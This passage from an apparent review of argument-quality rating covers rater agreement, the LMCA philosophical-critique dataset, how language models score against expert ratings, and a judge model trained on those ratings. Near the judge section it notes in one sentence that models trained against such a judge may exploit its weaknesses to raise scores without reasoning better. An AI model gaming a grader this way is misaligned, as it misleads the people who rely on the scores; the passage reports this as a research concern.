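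Averaging the models helped less than averaging people would have. On acceptable language, the average of two people's scores correlated at about 0.38 with the average of all five models and at 0.43 with a third person's scores. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even the average of an unlimited number of such models would agree with people less than one person does, though only slightly less on the two subjective questions. This comparison favors the models because it sets a group of them against a single person. If any two people's scores correlate at 0.357, the average of five people should correlate at about 0.62 with the average of two others.

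These results come from answers to three questions, only one of which had a checkable answer. Judging sufficiency seems more like the subjective questions, because there is no answer key for how much evidence is enough, but the study did not test this.

Ocampo and colleagues' rankings show a similar pattern for arguments. The rankings from Qwen2.5-72B with a plain prompt and Llama-70B with examples correlated at 0.82 with each other, but at 0.47 and 0.48 with the workers' ranking. Unlike in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, nobody knows how well two groups of workers would agree here. If the workers' ranking is noisy, even a model that perfectly captured their shared standard would have a low correlation with it. For noise alone to explain a correlation of 0.47, the reliability of the workers' ranking would have to be about 0.22 (0.47²). That seems low for a ranking based on about 22 comparisons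 per argument, so the two models probably share some preferences that the workers lack.

### Order and the speaker's gender

A model's choice between two arguments can depend on which one comes first. Ocampo and colleagues found that Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B answered "B" more often than "A" with every prompt and on every quality. The workers had chosen "B" on about 40% of pairs, so a model that always answered "B" would agree with them about 40% of the time. Mistral-22B with a plain prompt matched the workers on 43% of pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of −0.09 with theirs. Repeating the prompt with the arguments in the same order cannot correct this tendency. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal how often the model changes its choice.

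Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh tested for gender bias by adding the speaker's gender (woman or man) and a prejudiced sentence to the prompt. The average change from the original scores, ignoring direction, was between 0.03 and 0.22 points, on scales from 0 to 2 for three of the qualities and from 0 to 1 for objectivity.

GPT-4o's strength scores changed by 0.22 points on average when the speaker was a woman and by 0.19 when the speaker was a man. These figures are close, so much of the change may come from the altered prompt rather than from gender. The difference was larger for Gemma 2, whose persuasiveness scores changed by 0.09 points for women and 0.19 for men, mostly upwards for men. Because the prejudiced sentence and the speaker's gender appeared together, the test can't show whether Gemma 2 would also favour men if given only the speaker's gender.

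## Expert and model ratings of philosophical critiques

Most of the arguments in these studies came from debate websites, students or crowd workers. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected and personally rated arguments about ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Each item pairs a position, which states or defends a view, with a critique, which argues against it. The raters score the critique. Rating a short pair takes 5 to 15 minutes, and according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, some critiques take more than half an hour.

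The dataset has since grown and is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger version.

| Version | Positions | Critiques | Ratings | Critiques Cooper rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 442 | 951 | 1,458 | 946 |
| August 2026 | 560 | 1,461 | 2,140 | 1,445 |

### Why rate arguments and not conclusions

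Philosophers have no verified answers to questions such as whether people have free will or which moral theory is right. Cooper and colleagues think people can still evaluate arguments about these questions, and that doing so is less contentious than evaluating the conclusions. They also think the task is easier when raters see an argument next to the claims it responds to, and that judging one aspect at a time sometimes helps.

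Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, or that the theory has trouble with cases involving infinite amounts of good. Both objections are sensible if Alice has only stated the theory. If she has said that she is discussing only finite cases, the second becomes nearly irrelevant. If she has already explained why she accepts some counterintuitive results, Bob needs to do more than point out that many people find killing one to save five wrong. A utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism could agree on these assessments of Bob's objections.

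As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, yet both sides often consider the same arguments important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. But two philosophers can agree that an objection belongs in a textbook while one considers it fatal and the other a minor puzzle. A direct test would have the same people rate both the positions and the critiques, then compare how well they agree on each. The dataset contains ratings only of the critiques, so it can be used to measure agreement about arguments but not to compare it with agreement about conclusions.

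### Seven scores for each critique

Raters give seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | Can a reader who makes an effort work out what it is arguing? |
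| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the critique? |
| Single issue | Does it keep to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

A critique is itself an argument that a position fails, or at least has a problem. Centrality is close to relevance, and strength combines parts of acceptability and sufficiency.

The rubric ties the first two scores, centrality and strength, to changes in belief. In one of its examples, X and Y are independent claims, each with a 50% chance of being true, and Z follows if either is true, so Z has a 75% chance. If a critique showed that X is false, the chance of Z would fall to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only made X half as likely as before, its strength would be 0.5 and the chance of Z would fall to 62.5%. This is a drop of one sixth, which equals 1/3 × 0.5. Centrality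 multiplied by strength thus measures how much the critique should lower the confidence of someone who had found the position compelling. Raters start from this product when they choose the overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

Unlike the three criteria of cogency, the rubric also has a rule for critiques that make several points. A critique with one good argument and many bad ones normally gets the same product as the good argument would alone, although the bad ones lower its correctness. Under another rule, appeals to authority count for nothing. Such rules can raise agreement between raters by settling disputed questions in advance. For example, a rater who considers the consensus of philosophers some evidence for a view must still give a strength of 0 to a critique that only cites this consensus.

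### An "ought" from an "is"

One position in the dataset is that one can derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. The supporting argument is as follows: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Oesterheld, Cooper and Chi Nguyen rated two critiques of this argument. One is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The other is that the second premise makes a moral claim, because it has to mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do.

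| Critique | Strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| The first premise contains an "ought" | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 |
| The second premise makes a moral claim | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The first critique fails because the premise only reports a belief. Aunt Dahlia could believe that Bertie ought to marry Madeline even if he has no such duty. All three raters gave both critiques a centrality of 1 because either would defeat the argument if it succeeded. They therefore rated the importance of a critique's target separately from whether the critique succeeded.

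A defender of the argument could answer the second critique by pointing out that "All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" implies no obligation until someone knows what she believes, and would never imply one if she had no moral beliefs. The raters may have a good reply, but their agreement on a perfect score shows only that three people considered the critique decisive.

### Approval voting, and the product of two scores

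Under approval voting, people can vote for as many candidates as they like. One position is that it should be used for several reasons, including that voters can express their preferences honestly without voting strategically. A critique of that reason is based on an example in which Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Her most honest vote seems to be for both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and fears that B will beat A, she should vote only for A, so she still has to think strategically.

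Four people rated this critique. The table adds the product of their first two scores.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Strength ratings range from 0.55 to 0.94, but overall scores range only from 0.27 to 0.35. Finnveden rated the attack much stronger than Cooper did but its target less central, so the products of strength and centrality are almost equal for the two raters.

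Cooper and colleagues explain why raters who agree about a critique can still score its centrality and strength differently. Suppose a critique correctly says that approval voting fails a certain criterion but wrongly calls that criterion extremely important. If it targets the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, it has high centrality but low strength, because it shows only that approval voting fails an unimportant one. If it targets the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion, it has low centrality but high strength. Both readings are reasonable because critiques rarely state exactly which claim they attack. The product of the two scores should be the same on either reading, so Cooper and colleagues use only the product to compare raters or test models. They keep the separate scores because these help raters think through a critique and understand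 one another's ratings.

Multiplying scores by a number below 1 brings them closer together, which explains some of the narrowing in the table. If all four raters had given the average centrality of 0.42, their products would have ranged from 0.23 to 0.39, only slightly wider than the actual range of 0.21 to 0.34. The raters also agreed better on the overall score than on strength in this example, which counts against the idea that single aspects are easier to judge than the whole.

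### Agreement on 52 critiques

To measure agreement, Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner each rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. Lukas Gloor rated 43 of them and Finnveden 23. All of them made their first ratings without seeing the others'. The raters then discussed their disagreements in writing and in two meetings that lasted seven to eight hours in total, or about nine minutes per critique. They were supposed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed.

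Cooper and colleagues report a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings instead of kappa or alpha. The overall score gets half the weight, the product of centrality and strength a fifth, correctness and clarity a tenth each, and dead weight and single issue a twentieth each. If the person whose ratings serve as the standard found a critique very unclear, only clarity and the overall score count. Identical ratings give 0. On the approval-voting critique, Cooper's and Oesterheld's ratings differ by about 0.06.

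| Ratings compared with the raters' average final rating | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Each rater's first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Each rater's final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after checking them again, before discussion | 0.077 |

The final figures are small partly because the average includes each person's own final rating. With four raters, leaving it out would make the differences a third larger. The measure also doesn't correct for chance, and some scores hardly ever differ. In all the examples the paper prints, every rater gave 0 for dead weight and 1 for single issue. These figures therefore can't be compared with the kappas and alphas from other studies.

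Cooper rated most of the 52 critiques twice, which gives some idea of how consistent she is. Her second ratings were much closer to the group's eventual average, even though she hadn't yet seen the others' ratings, so her first and second ratings must differ by at least about 0.05 on average. The second time, she could check her ratings against those of the best language models, though she felt that this helped much less than rereading. She had also given many of her first ratings under earlier versions of the rubric. Her early distance from the group therefore includes both slips and the effects of changed instructions, neither of which is a disagreement with her colleagues about the arguments.

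After discussion, the raters were within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority of critiques they had at first rated very differently. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. This is the most direct evidence that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, but it is a single case.

Large disagreements remained on three critiques. One was of the position that lack of money does not reduce a person's freedom, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique is that this position counterintuitively makes someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs, even though both people live with the same constraint. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while the others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. On the weighted measure, Cooper and Oesterheld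 differ by about 0.40. They agree completely that the critique attacks a central claim, but disagree on how compelling the comparison is.

Someone who finds the comparison compelling is probably also inclined to reject the position. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that intuitions about an example often correlate with views about the conclusion, and that judging the argument is then hardly easier than judging the conclusion. But they found that this caused much less disagreement than differences over what a text meant.

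### The estimated ceiling of 0.85

The 2026 version uses a simpler measure for models. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, it is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall scores and the experts' average overall scores, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues describe a score of 100 as perfectly replicating the human ratings, but a model could be consistently stricter than the experts and still score 100.

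Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible rater would score about 85, because the human ratings are noisy. They base this on agreement between raters on about 50 critiques, each rated independently by four to six people, but they do not explain the calculation. In the usual formula, a perfect rater's expected correlation with noisy ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. A ceiling of 0.85 would then mean a reliability of about 0.72, which is also how strongly the ratings of two equally good experts working independently would correlate. For comparison, the correlation between two forecasters who rated the same rationales averaged 0.33.

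This figure is probably high partly because the dataset mixes many very bad critiques with some excellent ones. Raters found it harder to choose scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 than scores near the ends of the scale, and sometimes could find no concrete reason for a difference in that range. Their scores would probably correlate less if all the critiques had some merit.

The ceiling also assumes that disagreement among the experts is noise that no model could predict, but some of it may reflect one person's stable preferences. For example, if Cooper consistently rates critiques that appeal to intuition lower than her colleagues do, the difference lowers the estimated ceiling, but a model could learn it and score above 85. At least 782 of the 1,461 critiques have only one rating, and nearly all of those must be hers.

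### One main rater and her colleagues

Because Cooper rated almost everything, a model's score mostly measures how well it agrees with her. The others' ratings show that some people share her judgments, but they can't show that philosophers in general would. The four people who rated all 52 critiques now work together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they also co-wrote the paper that introduced the rubric. The Dagstuhl experts, who had also helped write the scheme they used, agreed much better with one another than with students. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

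Many critiques also show signs of who wrote them. Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and these are disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. The rating form hides the source, but Cooper and colleagues say that it is often obvious when a model wrote a critique. Raters who share a low opinion of such writing could agree on a low score before properly considering the argument. A model rating the critiques could also score well by recognising the style. Measuring agreement on the human-written critiques alone would show how much this affects the human raters.

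The selection of critiques may also have put models at a disadvantage. Cooper and colleagues had models write many critiques, then added some that the best model judges disagreed on and some that those judges had rated highly, including some they had overrated. Critiques that are hard for models to judge are therefore probably overrepresented, whereas nobody selected critiques because people had misjudged them.

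The dataset is available only on request, so outsiders cannot freely check the ratings. A few have used it to test models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) uses it as one of its tests of whether training a model to avoid risks also changes other aspects of its behaviour.

### Scores for language models

As of September 2025, GPT-5 was the best model that Cooper and colleagues had tested. They used the weighted difference to compare Cooper's first ratings of the critiques with those of GPT-5 and of three colleagues.

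| Colleague | Critiques | Difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

Both columns measure differences from Cooper's ratings alone, so neither has the advantage of being compared with an average. GPT-5's differences are 28% to 50% larger than the colleagues'. Part of this gap could arise because GPT-5 generally gives higher or lower ratings than Cooper.

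A second measure avoids that problem by considering only how a model ranks critiques of the same position. If Cooper gives two critiques 0.45 and 0.43 and the model ranks the second higher, its error is 0.02, the difference between Cooper's scores. A wrong choice between an excellent critique and a worthless one therefore counts far more than a wrong choice between near equals. Random guessing had an average error of 0.173, GPT-4o 0.146, Claude Opus 4.1 0.090 and GPT-5 0.080, slightly less than half the error of guessing. Since random guesses are wrong half the time, Cooper's scores for the two critiques in a pair differed by about 0.35 on average.

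One of Claude Opus 4's largest errors was on the argument about Aunt Dahlia. It gave the failed critique an overall score of 0.9, on the grounds that a premise reporting a belief about what someone ought to do brings a moral claim into the argument.

More recent results come from the Conceptual Reasoning Index, for which LMCA provides 60% of the score. Two other tests provide 20% each. One checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it considers A at least as probable as A and B together, and the other asks multiple-choice questions about decision theory. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The index's estimated ceiling is about 91. Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, collaborated on the index.

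Opus 5's 73.6 is a combined score for LMCA and two other tests, not a score for judging critiques alone. Its LMCA score must be at least about 56, because it would have needed that much to reach 73.6 even with 100 on both of the other tests. Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA scores are still well below the estimated ceiling of 85. Extrapolating from past scores, they loosely expect models to start approaching that ceiling in about a year.

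### A judge trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to reproduce the expert ratings. The researchers prompted the model to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, without any reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or digit before it produces one, and the researchers used these probabilities to calculate a weighted average of the ten digits. For example, if the model assigns a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the rating is 7.4. This method gives a critique the same rating every time, so there is no need to average several runs.

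The researchers trained the model to match its probabilities to a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If they had trained it only to get the average right, it could have matched a rating of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

The researchers divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways. Training reduced the ranking error on the test critiques every time, and closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned before each rating. For one of the five divisions, they also trained the model for longer and tested it on Mandarin translations:

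| Ranking error on test critiques | Before training | After 3 passes through the data | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run did better despite using fewer training critiques, 262 instead of 343. This suggests that a model can learn a good deal about how these experts judge from a few hundred ratings, though the longer run covers only one split of the data.

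Most of the improvement was in how the model scored very weak critiques. Among critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower out of 1, the untrained model gave 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written ones but only 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. How the critiques were selected could also explain the difference, since some of the model-written ones were included because other model judges had overrated them.

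The researchers tested the trained model on reworded critiques to find out whether it had only learned to mark down a certain style. Its ratings barely changed, and it kept its advantage over the untrained model, so the training did more than teach it to recognise particular wordings. But rewording doesn't change the type of objection. If language models often object that a proposal "ignores other values", the trained model could have learned to give that objection a low score without considering whether it applies to the position.

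Cooper rated nearly every critique in the dataset, so the tests also can't separate good judgment from her preferences. Ratings by philosophers outside the team would be a better check. The researchers hope to use model judges to train other models to argue better. They expect the models being trained to look for weaknesses in the judge, which could raise their scores without improving their reasoning.

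## Why raters disagree and what reduces it

A rater whose score differs from everyone else's may have made a mistake, read the argument differently, known more about the subject or wanted stronger evidence. Agreement coefficients don't distinguish between these causes. To raise agreement sensibly, researchers need to know which causes are present, because a remedy for one may not address another.

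### Four ways to disagree about one argument

Suppose several people must judge whether the premise of this argument is sufficient to support its conclusion: "Shops on the high street sold more during last summer's car-free weekend, so closing the street to cars permanently would help them."

The argument is missing a premise that connects one weekend to the rest of the year, so raters have to supply one. Raters who supply different premises are in effect rating different arguments. One rater supplies "People buy more where they can walk without traffic", finds that plausible, and accepts the argument. Another supplies "The novelty won't wear off", doubts it, and rejects the argument.

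Raters who supply the same premise may still have different background beliefs. One remembers that the town held a music festival that weekend, which could explain the extra sales, while another has never heard of the festival.

Raters may also disagree about how much support is enough. Two raters could both think there is a 70% chance that closing the street would help the shops. If one accepts anything more likely than not and the other wants 90%, only the first will mark the premise sufficient.

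Finally, a rater can make a slip, such as overlooking the word "permanently" and judging only whether the weekend went well. Stab and Gurevych's raters made similar slips with modal verbs.

Differences in standards should be the easiest to detect, because a strict rater will be strict about many arguments. In *ARGUS* (2026), seven students marked which comments contained a story. When the researchers ranked the students by how often they saw one, the order was the same across the whole dataset, so the differences in strictness were not random. The researchers also divided the students into two groups, and kappa rose to 0.50 and 0.61 within them. This increase is weaker evidence that the groups had different perspectives, because the researchers had grouped together students who agreed. Spotting a story is also a different task from judging sufficiency, though both require a rater to set a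 threshold.

A rater's standard can also depend on what the rating is for. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged either facts, such as whether an outfit matched a description, or whether the same facts broke a rule, such as a dress code. They were less willing to say that someone had broken the rule than that the relevant facts were present. Someone who thinks the council will act on the ratings may similarly want more evidence before calling the high-street argument sufficient.

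### Belief in the conclusion

People tend to rate an argument higher when they already accept its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, tested 40 American students who held definite views on both whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child and whether television violence causes real violence. The students read 40 one-sentence arguments on these questions, half for each side. Half of the arguments gave a relevant reason and half gave an irrelevant one. In one of the irrelevant ones, the claim was that television violence does not cause real violence, and the reason was that violent programmes contain mostly males. The students had to decide only whether the reason supported the claim.

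Raters accepted more arguments for their own side than for the other side. This effect accounted for 13% of the otherwise unexplained variation in their readiness to accept arguments about spanking, and 17% for arguments about television. But agreeing with a claim made them no better or worse at telling relevant reasons from irrelevant ones, so their beliefs seem to have changed how much support they required before accepting an argument.

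Wolfe and Kurby illustrate this distinction with two imaginary students:

| | Accepts sound arguments | Accepts unsound arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient student | 80% | 40% |
| Strict student | 60% | 20% |

The two students are equally good, by the standard measure, at distinguishing sound from unsound arguments. Even if they also ranked the arguments in the same order, and differed only in how strong an argument had to be for them to call it sound, they would still disagree about one argument in five.

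Wolfe and Kurby's second experiment, with 118 students, included people with no strong view, who were no better at distinguishing the arguments than those with strong views. Across all the students, those who believed a claim more tended to be readier to accept arguments for it than against it, with a correlation of 0.45 on spanking and 0.32 on television. Belief was far from the only source of error. In the first experiment, a student who leaned neither way would have correctly judged only about 59% of the arguments that television causes violence and about 66% of the arguments that it does not.

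Telling people to be objective does not remove their bias toward arguments they agree with. Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacies about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power, from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). They told participants to do their best to be objective and consider only the quality of the justifications. Participants still rated fallacies that supported their own view 2.63 on average, and those that opposed it 1.98. Attitudes explained about 21% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 7% for thinking style and scientific literacy together.

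The bias is stronger for arguments on one side of an issue than the other, but which side differs between studies. *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* examined ratings of persuasiveness from four studies. Attitudes had a clear effect in all 12 tests with arguments in favour of a proposal, but in only 3 of 12 tests with arguments against. Marin and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with attitudes explaining 29% of the variation for fallacies against a policy and 13% for those in favour.

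Some influence of belief may be reasonable. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, say that the usual idea of belief bias sets logic against belief, and argue that probabilistic theories of reasoning don't need this contrast. Suppose two people agree that the high street's extra sales were three times as likely if car-free streets help shops as if they don't. The person who gave the conclusion an 80% chance beforehand should now give it 92%, while the person who gave it 20% should now give it 43%. If a researcher asks whether it is now rational to draw the conclusion, they can give different answers without either making a mistake. But both should say yes if asked whether the sales figures support the conclusion at all.

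Wolfe and Kurby asked the second kind of question, so this explanation doesn't easily account for their result. It may account for part of the Finnish result. One of the 50 fallacies in that study was that cannabis should be legal because many users of harder drugs would then switch to it. That would be a fairly good reason if true, and supporters of legalisation may have grounds for believing it. But the fallacies also included personal attacks and circular arguments, which should not persuade anyone, whatever their prior beliefs.

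Belief bias lowers agreement between raters with opposing views but raises it between raters who share a view. A panel of cycling campaigners might agree almost perfectly that the high-street argument is strong.

### Error or a second valid answer

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement as noise and removed it by keeping the majority label or the average. Perspectivism instead treats disagreement between raters as information. Fleisig and colleagues argue that a rater who is far from the average may know more about the subject than the others, and is not necessarily careless or prejudiced. Romberg and colleagues apply this view to argument quality and hold that an argument can have several valid assessments.

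Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 collections of rated arguments and found that only 24 included each rater's individual labels. In the rest, nobody can check who disagreed with whom. Forty-five collections had no information about the raters' backgrounds, and only five recorded where raters stood on the issues. This is a serious gap, given the evidence on belief bias. In three collections, researchers excluded raters for disagreeing with other raters, which Romberg and colleagues criticise for treating diversity as error.

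When Romberg and colleagues pooled different groups' ratings of the Dagstuhl debate posts in a pilot analysis, agreement fell, which they take as a sign of high disagreement between groups. But adding inconsistent raters to consistent ones lowers alpha even if everyone has the same standard in mind. The pooled figures can be used to work out roughly how well a member of one group agreed with a member of another. If the groups shared a standard and differed only in random error, this should be about the square root of the product of their separate alphas. These are the results for overall quality:

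| Groups | Alpha within each | Alpha, pooled | Between groups, estimated | Expected with a shared standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, crowd | 0.44, 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Experts, students | 0.44, 0.23 | 0.13 | About 0 | 0.32 |
| Students, crowd | 0.23, 0.14 | 0.08 | About 0 | 0.18 |

Experts and crowd workers differed little more than random error would predict. A crowd worker seems to have agreed better with an expert than with another crowd worker, which makes sense if both aimed at the same standard and the expert was more consistent. Both findings fit the traditional view. The students, however, agreed with one another to some extent but with neither of the other groups. Romberg and colleagues calculate that a model predicting the students' average scores perfectly would still miss the experts' by 0.69 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 3.

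The students' ratings seem to reflect a second perspective, though it is odd that this perspective has nothing in common with that of either the experts or the public. The students' simpler definitions may explain part of the difference. A mistake in matching their ratings to the posts would also produce this pattern.

Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate errors from legitimate differences. They argue that the low agreement among the Dagstuhl experts, who had developed the scheme, shows that the task is largely subjective. Vague definitions or inconsistency by the experts could also explain the low agreement. Having each expert rate the same posts twice would help distinguish these explanations.

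Neither view fits all four sources of disagreement:

| Source | Which view fits | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Error | The rater gives a different answer on a second reading |
| Different unstated premises | Several valid answers, if the text allows each reading | Raters agree once the premise is written out |
| Different background beliefs | Several valid answers if the evidence is open, error if someone has missed an available fact | Raters agree once they have the same facts |
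| Different standards | Several valid answers, unless the instructions set the standard | One rater is stricter on many arguments |

Perspectivists still need a way to exclude raters who don't read the arguments, and Fleisig and colleagues suggest including check items with obvious answers. A rater who passes those checks and still disagrees about the high street should be taken seriously.

### Clearer guidelines and training

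Guidelines can settle several of these differences before rating starts. For the high-street argument, they could state the missing premise, rule out outside knowledge of the town, and define "sufficient" as making the conclusion more likely than not.

Borowiec and Castle asked five raters to think aloud while rescoring children's scientific arguments, to find out what the scoring guide had left unclear. They then revised the guide, but the clearer wording improved reliability only a little.

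Training had similarly modest results in *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), a study of how reliably people can rate intelligence reports. Fifteen people scored 64 reports about invented intelligence problems on eight criteria from the United States' standards for intelligence analysis, which include explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing logically. The raters were doctoral students or held higher degrees in the humanities, and all had marked essays before.

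Before scoring the 64 reports, the raters trained together for two hours. They studied the detailed rubric, scored sample reports alone, reached a consensus in groups of three, and then settled the differences between groups. They appeared to share an understanding of the criteria afterward, yet when they scored the 64 reports alone, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.37. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much the training helped, but it clearly did not make one rater's score dependable.

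### Narrowing what raters judge

A rubric can also raise agreement by replacing a hard question with an easy one, such as whether the high-street argument cites any sales figures. The marking lists in some critical-thinking tests do this.

Marcoci and colleagues' raters complained of this "box-ticking". One said of the rubric, "I felt it rewarded just putting headings and separating information." Another said that a rater who followed the rubric to the letter might count very weak evidence as good, while one who cared about quality might count it as poor. Such a rubric can lower agreement if only some raters follow it literally. If all of them do, agreement rises, but the scores measure something other than reasoning.

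Narrowing a rubric is harmless when it removes something irrelevant. One of the eight criteria concerned the effective use of visual information "where appropriate", and raters agreed very little about it. Leaving it out raised the reliability of three raters' average from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Charts have little to do with the quality of reasoning in these reports, so the shorter rubric was probably also a better measure. Dropping "clear and logical argumentation" would also have raised reliability if raters had disagreed about it just as much, but the score would then have omitted the quality it was meant to measure.

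### Separate scores or one overall score

Scoring each aspect separately should help if raters would otherwise attend to different things. Borowiec and Castle describe an earlier study in which nine people thought aloud while marking essays, and some paid attention to the handwriting or to whether the essay was boring. But raters can score aspects separately without knowing how much each one matters. Marcoci and colleagues' raters complained that the rubric did not explain how their scores would be combined, and said that their own ideas about the weights influenced their marks.

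The evidence is mixed on whether separate scores are more reliable than one overall score. In *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?*, Sievers (2023) cites one study that found no significant difference and two that favoured separate scores. Sievers then had 135 psychology students assess 30 short essays by one of three methods: separate scores, one overall score, or choosing the better of two. Separate scores were expected to be the most reliable, but reliability was low to moderate for both kinds of scoring.

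Reliability was high when raters compared texts, but it was measured with a different coefficient, which describes the ranking produced by all the choices together. Sievers cites a meta-analysis in which such rankings reached a reliability of 0.7 with about 13 comparisons per text and 0.9 with 26 to 37. High reliability in a ranking built from many choices doesn't mean that two raters would usually agree.

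### Pooling

Averaging several raters' scores had the largest measured effect. These are Marcoci and colleagues' figures for the full rubric:

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

This is close to what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters for each report. That is a low minimum, because the figure for three raters is an average over all possible trios, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.80. The invented problems also came with all the information needed to solve them, so the raters could not differ much in what they knew about the case. Raters would probably agree less about real intelligence reports.

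Averaging several raters' scores works best against careless mistakes, which tend to cancel out. It also evens out differences in strictness, as long as each argument gets a similar mix of strict and lenient raters. It removes the effect of raters' beliefs only if the panel includes people on both sides of the issue. If raters have filled in different unstated premises, the average combines scores for different versions of the argument.

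The average can even be worse than the best individual score. If only one rater in ten remembers the music festival and therefore knows why the sales figures are misleading, the other nine scores will outweigh that rater's.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* examines the same intelligence standards and identifies three assumptions behind them: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Pooling ratings helps only with the first assumption, consistency.

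### Discussion

Discussion lets the rater who remembers the festival tell the others. It can also reveal mistakes and unstated premises. Cooper and colleagues' philosophical raters, for example, agreed much more closely after discussing their disagreements.

But agreement also rises when raters defer to a confident or senior colleague. Suppose three raters each judge sufficiency correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on 58% of arguments, and a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If two of them always adopt the third's answer, agreement rises to 100%, but the group is right only 70% of the time. Someone who saw only the agreement figures would wrongly conclude that discussion had improved the ratings.

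Agreement after discussion therefore can't show whether raters learned anything from one another. A better test is to have them rate new arguments alone. If they have adopted a common standard, they should agree more than they did before the discussion, but if they merely gave way, they will probably go back to rating as they used to. The intelligence study comes close to this test, since its raters reached a consensus on the sample reports and then agreed poorly when they worked alone. Marcoci and colleagues leave open whether discussing each report before averaging the scores would make teams more reliable, and warn that it could introduce bias. Keeping the scores from before the discussion would at least show which raters changed their scores and whose scores they moved closer to.

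## Whether raters agree more about single inferences than about whole arguments

Researchers can also ask raters to judge each inference in an argument separately. If people agree more about single inferences than about whole arguments, researchers could combine reliable judgments of the inferences into a reliable judgment of the whole argument.

The three-sentence text about the late dinner guest shows why this might work. It infers from the station board that the train is late, from the timetable that the guest will be late, and from the soufflé that dinner should start without him. A rater who judges only the first inference reads one sentence and mainly has to consider whether station boards are accurate. Someone rating the whole text must also decide how much a weak third inference should count against two good ones, so two raters who agree about all three inferences can still give the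 text different marks.

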